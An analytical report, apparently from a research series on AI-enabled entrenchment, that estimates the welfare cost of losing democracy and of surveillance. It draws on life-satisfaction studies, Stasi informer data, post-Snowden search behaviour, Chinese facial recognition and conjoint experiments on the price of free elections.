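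But the result for closed autocracies is fragile. Its confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.54, and the ranking of regimes changes when Prati uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. Authoritarian regimes then come last, at 0.66 points below full democracies, while hybrid regimes are 0.52 points below and flawed democracies 0.36. The study therefore doesn't show that life satisfaction recovers when a dictator stops holding elections.

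People with a great deal of confidence in their government rated their lives 0.76 points higher than people with none, a larger difference than any of these gaps. Some of this could be because satisfied people are more trusting, but a regime that controls the news might be able to keep satisfaction up by keeping trust up.

### East Germany after 1990

Few populations have changed political systems as quickly as East Germans did. Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields followed them through the 1990s in *Investigating the Patterns and Determinants of Life Satisfaction in Germany Following Reunification*, and found that higher household incomes explained only about 12% of the rise in their life satisfaction. They attributed most of the rise to better average circumstances, "such as greater political freedom". This looks like strong evidence that people value freedom far more than money.

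The paper's mention of political freedom is an interpretation. Average circumstances include anything that improved for everyone at once, such as new roads, cleaner air and better shops as well as elections, and the data don't show how much of the improvement was due to each. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Reunification in Germany* (2002), has the same 12% but gives public services as its example of better circumstances.

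Even the 12% is uncertain. The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* lists results from another paper by the same researchers. In that paper, satisfaction rose by 0.545 points between 1991 and 1996, and higher incomes accounted for about half of the rise. It rose by another 0.144 points by 2001, with almost no contribution from income. On these figures, income would explain nearly 40% of the rise over the decade.

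A bigger problem is that these studies start in 1991, just after the East German economy had collapsed, and the whole improvement disappears if you start one year earlier. Easterlin and Plagnol (2008), in *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany*, found a survey from June 1990, when average satisfaction was 6.59. It fell by 0.55 points over the next year, as businesses closed and unemployment soared, and had only recovered to 6.51 by 1999. In later figures from Easterlin, listed by the World Database of Happiness, it was 6.57 in 1990 and 6.55 in 2004.

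So much else changed that even a large effect of freedom would be hard to find. East German unemployment rose from about 11% to 19% between 1991 and 1999, while West Germany sent money worth over 40% of East German GDP. Between 1990 and 1999, East Germans became much more satisfied with the environment and the goods they could buy, and less satisfied with their health, work and childcare. People in Hungary and part of Russia also became less satisfied as their economies collapsed during the move away from communism.

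June 1990 is also a poor baseline for life under a dictatorship. The Berlin Wall had been open for seven months, and East Germans had already voted in a free election. The near-zero change from 1990 to 2004 is therefore mostly the difference between people who had just become free and people who had been free for some time.

*Are the Supporters of Socialism the Losers of Capitalism?* (Deter and Lange, 2021) has a baseline closer to the right one. In 1990, interviewers asked East Germans how satisfied they had been five years earlier, when the dictatorship was still secure. The 678 people in this study gave an average of 6.23 for 1985, compared with an average of 6.42 from 1990 to 2018. That is a gain of about 0.2 points, though the revolution they had just lived through may have coloured their memories in 1990.

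The average gain is small, but the changes in satisfaction differed greatly between political groups. Deter and Lange found that satisfaction rose by 0.68 points more among people who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 than among the politically inactive majority. Among supporters of the regime, meaning members of the ruling party and people who had worked in sensitive state jobs such as the police and army, the change was 0.96 points lower than among the inactive majority. There were 153 protesters and 125 supporters of the regime, so the two differences almost cancel out in the average.

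A new dictatorship might divide people in the same way, with its opponents losing a lot and its supporters gaining. A sum of WELLBYs counts the supporters' gains in full, including any pleasure they take in their privileges. The protesters' gain also includes more than the value of political freedom. The old regime had kept its opponents out of good jobs, and Deter and Lange think the end of this discrimination explains much of the change.

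### North Korean defectors

*Perceived Trajectories of Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 300 North Korean defectors living in South Korea and 5,089 other South Koreans.

| Satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Defectors | South Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| Five years ago, as recalled | 3.46 | 6.18 |
| Now | 5.30 | 5.91 |
| Expected in five years | 7.82 | 6.87 |

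The defectors reported a gain of 1.84 points, one of the largest differences in this literature. If it were all due to political freedom, a year without freedom would amount to nearly half a DALY. But defectors also escape hunger, poverty and the danger of the journey. At the Treasury's rate, raising someone's income by a factor of about two and a half would explain the whole gain, and the income gap between the two Koreas is far larger.

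Defectors aren't typical North Koreans, since people who were content would have had less reason to risk leaving. They also recalled their old satisfaction after seeing how people live in the South, so someone who would have answered 5 at the time might remember that life as a 3. The lower score isn't how satisfied the person felt at the time, though an analyst could regard it as better informed. Some of the 300 may also have left North Korea more than five years before the survey.

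### Afghanistan after 2021

Afghanistan moved in the opposite direction. In 2022, the year after the Taliban regained power, Afghans rated their lives an average of 1.28 out of 10, according to *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history* (Pereira, 2025). The world average was 5.48, and no country had recorded a lower score than Afghanistan's since such surveys began in 1946. KabulNow's *Afghanistan Again Ranked World's Least Happy Country in 2026 Global Happiness Report* (2026) reports that the country's score in the 2026 World Happiness Report is 1.45, nearly 2.7 points lower than in 2013.

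Attributing the whole 2.7-point fall since 2013 to Taliban rule would be wrong, because that period includes eight years of war before the Taliban returned. Amu TV also lists economic collapse and a growing humanitarian crisis since the takeover, alongside the restrictions on women and girls. The regime surely caused some of the poverty, but that part should be counted as lost income.

Comparing men and women roughly separates the effect of the Taliban's restrictions from that of poverty, because both sexes live in the same ruined economy but the restrictions fall mostly on women. Afghan women averaged 1.26, according to KabulNow's *Afghanistan Named the Saddest Country in the World Again* (2026). If the national average of 1.45 covers equal numbers of men and women, men averaged about 1.64, nearly 0.4 points higher.

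A gap of 0.4 seems surprisingly small given what Afghan women have lost. One reason may be that scores are already near the bottom of the scale and have little room to fall. The gap also leaves out losses that men and women share, including the loss of political freedom. But women might have been less satisfied than men before 2021 too, and many have lost jobs and income because of the restrictions. The gap is too rough a measure to base a price on by itself.

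Scores this low also create a problem for the WELLBY as a unit. If the neutral point is 2, a reference person whose satisfaction fell from 6 to 1.45 would lose 4.55 WELLBYs a year, more than the 4 they would lose by being dead. The average Afghan's life would then be worse than no life. Few Afghans would agree, which is a reason to doubt that the neutral point is as high as 2 in a country where nearly everyone answers near the bottom of the scale.

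### Satisfaction with freedom to choose

The World Happiness Report compares countries on "freedom to make life choices", and Deseret News (2026) lists this freedom among the factors that researchers see as driving the latest happiness levels. The measure seems well suited to pricing entrenchment. Using a model based on the report's, Flavin estimates that national satisfaction would be 0.83 to 0.86 points higher if everyone were satisfied with this freedom than if nobody were. By that estimate, average life satisfaction would fall by about 0.34 points if the satisfied share fell from 90% to 50%.

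But the question behind it is whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life". Most people probably think of their job, family and money when they answer. A poor single parent in Denmark might be dissatisfied, while a well-paid engineer in Shanghai who never thinks about elections might be satisfied. Because the question is about satisfaction, the answers may also reflect a country's general mood, which affects life satisfaction too.

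Loriente's findings support this doubt. He used a similar question about how much choice and control people have over their lives, and decades of democracy barely changed the answers. The 0.34 points shouldn't be used as the value of being able to vote, but they could still be useful for pricing a regime that assigned people jobs or decided whom they could marry.

### Fear and false answers

People in a police state may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they are unhappy. If even one person in five added two points to their real score, the average would be 0.4 points too high, enough to hide almost all of the loss implied by Loriente's estimate.

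Easterlin and Plagnol considered whether this had happened in East Germany. They point out that people have more reason to lie about politics than about their own lives. Even under the dictatorship, East Germans had sent newspapers plenty of complaints about economic conditions, though within limits the party accepted. Their answers in the June 1990 survey were roughly what honest people would have said: little more than 3 out of 10 for some parts of life, particularly the environment and the supply of goods, and high scores for work and childcare.

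It is decent evidence that people answered honestly in 1990, but the dictatorship was already collapsing by then, and they may have answered differently when it was secure. The low scores from Afghanistan show that people under a harsh regime will sometimes report misery. They might be more careful where they think the government will read their answers, as it easily could in a country where AI monitors phone calls.

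Researchers can test for false answers with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am satisfied with my life". Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one.

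As an invented example, suppose the first group averages 2.0 statements and the second 2.6. Then about 60% of people are satisfied. If 75% say they are satisfied when asked directly, roughly 15% are probably hiding their dissatisfaction. A real experiment would need a large sample because the method is imprecise. It would also give only the share of satisfied people, so researchers would need further assumptions to correct an average score. They couldn't borrow a correction from an experiment about support for a dictator, because people have more reason to lie about that than about their life satisfaction.

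### What people compare their lives with

Even honest answers can understate the loss, because the top of Gallup's ladder is the best possible life for the respondent. If a regime closes off careers, travel and public life, the best life people can imagine for themselves may get worse. They could then report the same position on the ladder even though they are worse off.

People's standards can rise when they become free. After unification, East Germans could compare themselves with West Germans, and Easterlin and Plagnol found that satisfaction followed relative income more closely than absolute income. Satisfaction scores may therefore miss some of the benefit of unification. To check for this, interviewers could ask people to rate a few invented lives as well as their own. If people in a democracy and an autocracy rated the same invented life differently, researchers could adjust the scores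 for the difference.

### Whether people get used to it

Surveys can test whether differences in satisfaction fade, whatever philosophers decide about adaptive preferences. The little evidence available suggests that these differences last. Loriente found that the benefit of living under democracy between the ages of 18 and 25 didn't shrink as people got older, and for life satisfaction it may have grown. In Germany, Deter and Lange found that the protesters' advantage appeared just after 1990 and stayed fairly stable for almost three decades.

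Both findings concern people who gained freedom, and the protesters also gained better jobs. Nobody has followed the same people for decades after they lost a democracy. If people do adapt to that loss, the total loss in life satisfaction would be much smaller. For example, a loss of half a point that halved every ten years would average only 0.17 points over forty years.

On a strict WELLBY approach, that would actually reduce the harm, because people would be more satisfied. Any value that agency has in itself belongs on its own line.

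### Low, middle and high figures

The table gives three estimates for someone who loses a working democracy to a surveillance autocracy for forty years. The DALY column uses the reference person's neutral point of 2.

| Estimate | WELLBYs lost per person-year | DALYs per person-year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.07 | 0.02 | Politics has no effect of its own, and people lose only the satisfaction that goes with the income loss seen after past breakdowns |
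| Middle | 0.4 | 0.1 | A lost year of democracy does as much harm as Loriente finds a gained year does good, and people in autocracies answer honestly |
| High | 1 | 0.25 | The larger gaps between countries, of about 0.7 points after adjusting for income, are all due to politics, and false answers and lowered standards hide another 0.3 |

The middle figure is the most reasonable starting point, but it relies heavily on one study. The low figure is easier to defend than it may look, because studies of countries that changed regime found little change in life satisfaction. The 0.3 in the high figure is a guess, equal to the rise in the average if about one in seven people added two points to their answer.

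The low and middle figures already include the effect of lower incomes, so an analyst who uses either should not add lost income separately. The high figure comes from studies that held income constant, so an analyst who uses it should add lost income. The middle and high figures probably include some of the effect of worse health. The analyst still needs to add early deaths to whichever figure they use, because the surveys cover only living people.

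The other cases need different figures. People in a rich society who have no say in government might lose no income compared with a democracy. If lost income accounts for 0.25 points of the middle figure, they would lose a little under 0.2 WELLBYs a year. The middle figure falls to 0.08 for someone whose existing autocracy becomes permanent and who could otherwise have expected 8 free years out of 40. People under violent tyranny could lose several WELLBYs a year, as the Afghan scores suggest.

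These estimates might be too low for permanent rule, because people in past autocracies could still hope for change. The North Korean defectors expected to reach 7.82 within five years, well above what other South Koreans expected for themselves. People who believed their rulers could never be removed would have less to look forward to, and no survey has measured how much that would lower their satisfaction.

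## Estimate the cost of surveillance

The welfare cost of surveillance needs its own estimate, separate from the cost of losing the power to vote a government out. A government can watch its people closely and still lose the next election, while a poor military regime might cancel elections but be unable to afford surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems for monitoring and policing, including American licence-plate readers, British vans with live facial recognition, and systems in China and Russia. It found weak safeguards against misuse in democracies as well as autocracies.

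AI makes watching people much cheaper. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers, together 1.3% of the population. A regime with good enough AI could watch people more closely with far fewer staff.

### What the Stasi's informers cost East Germans

Most informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how this surveillance affected people in the two decades after the dictatorship fell.

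Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany's central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office chose its own way of watching its territory, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border where little else did. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or where important factories stood. The researchers also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that local peculiarities wouldn't drive the results.

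The study classified people by where they lived in 1989 and followed them in surveys until 2010, even if they moved. In the average county, 0.38% of people were active informers. The standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, about the typical difference between neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
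|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |
| Monthly income of people in work | 5.4% lower, or €84 |

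Political interest was lower immediately after reunification, but the income gap became clear only in the mid-1990s. This timing fits Lichter and colleagues' explanation that less trusting people invested less in education and did worse in a market economy. Less education can account for about half of the lost income. The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi. The 2021 published version also reports lower trust, lower income and more unemployment.

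The result for trust depends heavily on the border comparison. Across all of East Germany, people from heavily watched counties reported slightly more trust. But there is good reason to believe the border comparison, because the neighbouring counties hadn't differed noticeably in unemployment, voter turnout or religion before the war. The income result is less sensitive to the method, since even the simple comparison shows a loss of about 4%.

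### Converting the income loss

The 5.4% income loss lowers log income by 0.056. Because the loss is already measured in income, its income equivalent is also 5.4%.

0.056 ÷ 0.693 = 0.081 halvings per person-year

0.081 ÷ 3 = 0.027 DALYs per person-year

The second line uses Coefficient Giving's rate of three doublings per DALY. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.009 to 0.045. The estimate is an average for everyone in work, including people no informer ever reported on, so an analyst can apply it to a whole working population.

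Lichter and colleagues also estimate that without the Stasi, incomes would have been about 17% higher, closing up to half of the wage gap between East and West Germany. They treat the Stasi's absence as a reduction of 2.84 standard deviations in spying. The 17% figure implies a burden of 0.077 DALYs per person per year, but it is a big extrapolation from differences between neighbouring counties, all of which had informers. In simpler comparisons of East German districts, surveillance accounts for only about 7% of the East–West gap in income per head. The figure of 0.027 is a safer starting point.

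Both figures measure earnings after the surveillance had ended. An entrenched regime would keep it going, and nobody knows whether the yearly loss would then be larger or smaller. The loss of earnings could also disappear if AI did most of the work, because people would live on handouts whether or not they trusted others.

Lost trust might also make people less satisfied with their lives, apart from its effect on income. Suppose that one standard deviation more trust raises satisfaction by 0.2 points (an invented figure) when income stays the same. One standard deviation more informers would then cause a loss of 0.02 WELLBYs a year, or 0.005 DALYs for the reference person. Trust's effect on satisfaction would have to be more than five times as large for this loss to match the loss from lower income.

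Cameras might damage trust less than informers did, because they don't require anyone to betray a friend. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to have less effect on trust between people, though it could still reduce trust in institutions. They also cite reports that China still uses many informers, so people there may have to worry about both kinds of surveillance.

### What people stopped searching for and reading

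In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting internet and phone data on a huge scale. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) reports that, nearly two years later, 87% of Americans had heard of the programmes. The revelations let researchers see what people do when they learn that someone may be watching them.

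Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had rated for sensitivity. Searches for terms that seemed likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%.

Wikipedia readers also seem to have avoided sensitive topics. Total monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks fell 19% after the revelations, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million. The immediate drop was about a third, according to a statistical model that allows for the existing trend. Some of the drop may have been unrelated to surveillance, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism for a while.

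Most of these readers were in little danger, since looking up a dirty bomb is legal and almost never leads to arrest. People under a regime that jails its critics have much more reason to be careful. But they may have assumed for years that someone was watching, in which case new surveillance would change their behaviour less.

### Why welfare surveys miss self-censorship

Much of the harm from self-censorship falls on other people. Someone who skips an article about dirty bombs is probably no less satisfied with life that evening. But if a nurse is too frightened to reveal that her hospital is hiding deaths, its patients may suffer more than she does. They can't tell an interviewer about this harm because they don't know that a warning was withheld. Their later illnesses would count in DALYs, but nobody would trace them to the nurse's silence.

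Effective surveillance can make a country look better on the usual measures. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) mathematically models how people weigh speaking out against the risk of punishment. In the model, perfect surveillance silences everyone except the bold, however much the others want to object.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town openly criticise the government, and the police catch and imprison 100 of them. The police then install perfect surveillance. Only 20 people dare to continue, and all 20 go to prison. An estimate based on harm to prisoners would show a large improvement, because the number of prisoners has fallen by 80%, even though 980 people have stopped saying what they think.

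The same problem affects estimates of protest, because a city may have few demonstrations whether its citizens are contented or frightened.

### Facial recognition in China in the 2010s

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese police contracts for facial recognition, an early form of AI surveillance, with news reports of local unrest. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. They also found the same response when they looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. This suggests that the pattern wasn't just due to other differences between places, such as fast-growing cities having both more protests and more money for technology.

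Weather also provides a test of whether the technology worked. In places where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that usually encourages unrest had a quarter less effect. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Facial recognition bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the result can't be explained simply by well-run cities being quicker to adopt new technology. Police departments also hired fewer people after buying AI, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

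This is good evidence that facial recognition helped the police prevent protests. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show AI is the main reason for China's political stability. It also doesn't provide a price for surveillance, because they didn't measure whether people under more surveillance were poorer, less trusting or less happy.

### AI monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Chinese agencies now use AI for much more than recognising faces. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for an Australian think tank, found it in policing, courts and prisons. The government is pushing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. It is also developing systems to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the markets are small, so the state is paying for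 better ones.

AI also does much of China's online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed over 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need humans for cultural and political judgment, though probably fewer as the technology improves. Much of their evidence comes from advertisements, company filings and government purchases, which show what agencies want more reliably than how well the technology works.

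Some of the sellers' claims deserve scepticism. Manufacturers at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even core motivation (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). A camera that can't read motives could still do harm, because people who believe the claim may become more careful about what they say and whom they meet. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) warns that greater reliance on AI might create new vulnerabilities for the regime while removing old ones.

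Monitoring can also reach people in free countries. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said in promotional material that the results could go to Chinese embassies and agents watching protests abroad. A Uyghur in Germany who stays away from a protest because of such monitoring has lost some freedom, but an estimate that counts only people living under the regime would omit that loss.

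### When people approve of being watched

Some people may welcome surveillance. If their approval is sincere and well informed, pricing all surveillance as a loss would be wrong. But people who tell an interviewer that they approve may do so because surveillance makes them safer, because they don't know how the government uses it, or because they are afraid to object.

The Chinese government emphasises safety. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, credits AI with much of China's safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. A national fall in one year is weak evidence that AI prevents crime, because many other things could have caused it. Researchers would need to compare places with more and less of the technology. If AI does prevent crime, an analyst should subtract the value people put on the added safety from the cost of being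 watched.

Researchers could run an experiment to test whether people approve of surveillance because they lack information. They would tell a random half of the respondents how the government uses surveillance against its critics, then ask everyone whether they approve. If approval were lower in the informed half, ignorance would explain part of the approval. Telling people that surveillance prevents crime would be a weaker test of the safety explanation, because people in China may already have heard that argument many times.

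Fear is harder to test, because someone too frightened to criticise the government would claim to approve of it no matter what the researchers told them. Learning about repression could also make others more afraid to answer honestly. A list experiment, which hides each person's answer, would help separate fear from real approval.

Surveillance can seriously harm a minority even if a large majority sincerely approves of it. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so a national approval rate would hardly change if every one of them objected. People who expect cameras to catch thieves may be right to welcome them, but people whose language the police are training AI to monitor have much more to lose. An analyst should estimate the losses of heavily targeted groups separately instead of assigning everyone the average loss.

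### Adding surveillance without counting it twice

For a democracy that keeps free elections but begins watching everyone, an analyst can use 0.027 DALYs per person-year on its own, if the new surveillance is about as intrusive as a one-standard-deviation increase in informers. Nobody has established how many cameras or AI monitors would match that, so the range should start at zero. The €84 a month figure covers only people in work. Including people without jobs raises it to €108, and an analyst who uses the larger figure shouldn't also count income lost to unemployment.

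For a surveillance autocracy, adding the Stasi figure of 0.027 DALYs per person-year to the general loss would usually be a mistake, because it would count some of the cost of surveillance twice. Past autocracies watched their people too, so the income lost after democracies broke down already includes some of that cost. The income loss averaged 0.016 DALYs per person-year over forty years, and adding the Stasi figure would almost triple it. The middle estimate from life satisfaction, 0.1 DALYs per person-year, also includes whatever fear and distrust surveillance caused in the autocracies people had lived under.

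Adding to the estimate makes sense only if AI would make surveillance more intrusive than it was in those countries. If the difference equaled one standard deviation of Stasi informers, the middle estimate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.13.

No existing study prices self-censorship. Data on searches and page views can show that people hold back, but not what an unread article or an abandoned protest was worth. This loss belongs on the separate line for agency, since speaking and organising are part of having a say in the rules. If the value on that line already includes the effect of people being afraid to speak, the analyst shouldn't count self-censorship again.

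## Estimate what people would trade for political freedom

Life satisfaction changes little in the first years after a country becomes an autocracy, but people might still give up a lot to prevent it. Researchers can test this by asking people to choose between political freedom and more income. These choices imply that a year without free elections is equivalent to about 0.38 DALYs for the median American and about 0.11 for the median respondent in urban China. The middle estimate based on life satisfaction is 0.1.

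### How a conjoint experiment produces a price

Asking people outright how much money they would want in exchange for free elections works badly, because it costs nothing to answer that democracy is priceless. In a conjoint experiment, they choose between two invented societies that differ in several ways at once. One might offer free elections, frequent crime and an income of $5,000 a month, and the other no elections, safe streets and $7,000. The researchers vary each feature at random, so they can measure how much each one changes the chance that people choose a society. The price of elections is

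price = effect of free elections on choice ÷ effect of income on choice

Suppose free elections raise the chance by 30 percentage points, and extra income equal to the national average raises it by 20. People would then demand 30/20, or 1.5, times the national average income as compensation for losing free elections.

Researchers usually also ask people to rate each society, and they can do the same division with the ratings. The two prices often differ. For example, someone might always choose the society with elections but rate the other one only slightly lower.

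### Brazil, France and the United States

*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports a survey of about 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States, conducted in the winter of 2021–22. Each person rated seven pairs of societies. The ratings imply that people would want extra income worth 168% of the national average in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France to accept a society without free elections. The French would want nearly as much (200%) to give up public health insurance, while Americans would want only 54%.

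About 75% of respondents would prefer a society with elections to an otherwise identical one without them. Adserà and colleagues estimate that incomes in the society without elections would have to rise by about 400% for most people in Brazil and France to prefer it, and by about 500% for most people in the United States.

This is good evidence that most people in these countries care about elections, but the exact percentages are much less reliable. The incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so two societies never differed by more than 45% of average income. Respondents valued elections more than a difference of that size. Whether the true price is 100% or 500% depends on how much a second or third income would matter to them, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers defend their straight-line estimate by saying that they found no sign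 of people weighing losses more heavily than gains, but that doesn't show that a third income is worth as much as the first.

Many respondents may also have paid little attention to income. About 40% of the French sample appeared to dislike living in a richer country, even if they would be richer themselves. Some of this must be noise, since each person gave only fourteen ratings. But if people overlook income, its measured effect shrinks and the estimated price of elections rises. The estimate is even higher when respondents choose between societies instead of rating them. Elections raised the chance of choosing a society by 40 to 50 percentage points, while an extra average income raised it by only about 10, which implies a price of 400% to 500% of average income.

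### Eight countries with a wider range of incomes

The same researchers fixed part of this problem in a larger study, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026). They offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average and added a feature for how often people are afraid to walk alone at night. They surveyed about 2,000 people in most of the eight countries in spring 2025, and each person saw eight pairs. The average American price, based on ratings, was 110% of average income, half the figure in the earlier study. American opinion could have changed in three years, but the wider range of incomes is a likelier explanation.

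The researchers also estimated a price for each respondent from 41 characteristics, such as age, income and political beliefs. The table shows the median estimate for each country.

| Country | Compensation demanded, from choices | From ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 198% |
| United States | 119% | 117% |
| Mexico | 90% | 103% |
| South Africa | 80% | 65% |
| Philippines | 67% | 50% |
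| India (cities) | 46% | 56% |
| Singapore | 41% | 53% |
| China (cities) | 27% | 25% |

Choices and ratings differ by up to 28 percentage points, and neither is consistently higher, but the ranking hardly changes. The estimated price is above 91% for three-quarters of the American respondents and below 36% for three-quarters of the Chinese respondents.

The prices depend more on how many pairs people have already seen. The average price is higher in all eight countries when only the first pair is used, rising from 125% to 216% in the United States and from 26% to 52% in China. The first-pair estimates are imprecise, especially for the Philippines, but in every country income had less effect on the first choice than on all the choices together. People may choose on principle at first and consider income only later, which would be a reason to trust the later answers more. But the earlier answers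 would be more reliable if people get tired and fall back on income because it is the one feature that is easy to compare.

All the respondents came from online panels, which tend to miss poorer and less educated people. When Adserà and colleagues reweighted the Chinese answers to match the population's age, sex and education, the average price fell from 26% to 18%. Reweighting made little difference in most of the other countries.

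### Converting the prices into doublings of income

Someone who wants 119% more income to give up elections wants 2.19 times what they have now. With logarithmic utility, that is

log₂(2.19) = 1.13 doublings

If people demand 119% more income to accept losing elections, this implies they would give up 54% of their income to keep them, since an equal proportional fall leaves 1 ÷ 2.19 = 46%. For China, 27% more income is 0.34 doublings, and people would give up 21%. The table uses the median prices from choices and Coefficient Giving's rate of three income doublings per DALY.

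| Country | Doublings per person-year | Income people would give up | DALYs per person-year | Doublings, using the income curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1.43 | 63% | 0.48 | 2.31 |
| United States | 1.13 | 54% | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Mexico | 0.93 | 47% | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| South Africa | 0.85 | 44% | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Philippines | 0.74 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| India (cities) | 0.55 | 32% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
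| Singapore | 0.50 | 29% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| China (cities) | 0.34 | 21% | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in the simple conversion. The published price assumes that every extra dollar has the same effect on people's choices, but the conversion assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the last. Adserà and colleagues found that the second assumption is right, since raising income from 2 to 2.5 times the average had hardly any effect on the ratings.

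They also fitted a curve that lets extra income matter less as income rises, which allows a more direct calculation. On the American curve, moving from half the average income to the average raises the chance of choosing a society by 18 percentage points, and moving from the average to twice the average raises it by another 18. This is what a logarithm predicts, and the pattern holds roughly in the other seven countries. Free elections raise the chance by 26 points among Americans, so they are worth 26.2 ÷ 18.1 = 1.45 doublings of income, or 0.48 DALYs per person-year.

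The correction matters most where the price is high. It makes almost no difference for China but raises Argentina's price to 2.31 doublings, which means an Argentine would want five times the average income. That is far more than anyone in the experiment was offered, so the figure is an extrapolation.

The incomes in the 2023 study were all close to the average, where a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01 to log income. The correction therefore turns the American price of 219% into 2.19 units of log income, or 3.2 doublings. At three doublings per DALY, a year without elections would be slightly worse than a year of being dead. Hardly anyone believes that, which is a good reason to prefer the newer study.

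Dollar prices would mislead in a different way. At purchasing power parity, the average American wants about $7,500 a month to give up elections, and the average Chinese respondent wants about $360. The American price is more than twenty times the Chinese one, mostly because Americans are richer. Measured in doublings, it is three to five times the Chinese one.

The study also shows why a single dollar price won't work for everyone in a country. Adserà and colleagues compared hypothetical societies that offered the respondent more than the average income with those that offered less. Elections affected choices about equally in both groups, but their dollar price was two to four times as high in the higher-income group, because extra money mattered less there. The reference person earns the average income, so the table applies to them directly.

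### The other political freedoms

Free elections are one part of political freedom. In *The value of liberal democracy*, Ferrer and colleagues (2025) priced five other parts separately, using surveys in seven countries in mid-2024. They told respondents whether the government censored critical media, restricted opposition protests, ignored court rulings, bypassed parliament or bent the law. The table gives the compensation respondents demanded, as a share of average income, for elections and three of the other parts. The last column gives the total for all six.

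| Country | Fair elections | Uncensored media | Obeying the courts | Free protest | All six added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 60% | 30% | 31% | 17% | 194% |
| Britain | 72% | 38% | 35% | 23% | 219% |
| Hungary | 72% | 39% | 38% | 24% | 233% |
| Israel | 90% | 41% | 36% | 16% | 219% |
| Poland | 96% | 62% | 51% | 28% | 303% |
| Spain | 102% | 62% | 64% | 48% | 379% |
| Sweden | 197% | 132% | 90% | 48% | 544% |

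In every country, people demanded more compensation to give up elections than to give up any other principle. But elections account for only about a third of the total for all six principles. A regime that took away all six would therefore do much more damage than one that only rigged the vote, and a ruler who removed them one at a time might meet little resistance at each step.

Multiplying the eight-country prices by three on this basis would be a mistake. Respondents in that study were told that a society had no free elections, but nothing about its newspapers or courts. Many probably assumed that those weren't free either, so the price of elections already includes some of the other freedoms. Ferrer's respondents were told about the courts and the press, which may be one reason the British price is only a third of the 219% that Americans demanded in 2023. Both studies used the same narrow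 range of incomes, so their percentages are probably too high. The relative sizes of the six prices are more useful, because they don't depend on the effect of income.

An analyst could reasonably go above the price of elections for a surveillance autocracy, which would take away all six. The price of elections alone is closer to what people lose in a rich society where the press is still free but elections decide little.

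### Safety, health and hard times

People would also trade elections for safety. In the eight-country study, Americans valued free elections as much as being unafraid to walk alone at night on 46 more days out of every 100. That is about the difference between what Americans call being "frequently" and "rarely" afraid. The figure was 98 days in Argentina and 15 in China and Singapore. Safety was the best predictor of people's choices in Singapore and the second best, after income, in China and India.

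Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran similar experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. In all six countries, people valued living in a safe country with free and fair elections above most other things. Many would give up elections to avoid living somewhere dangerous, but not to become richer. The finding about wealth is hard to reconcile with the eight-country study, in which urban Indians would trade elections for about 50% more income. The two teams described different societies and offered different personal benefits, and conjoint results can be sensitive to these differences.

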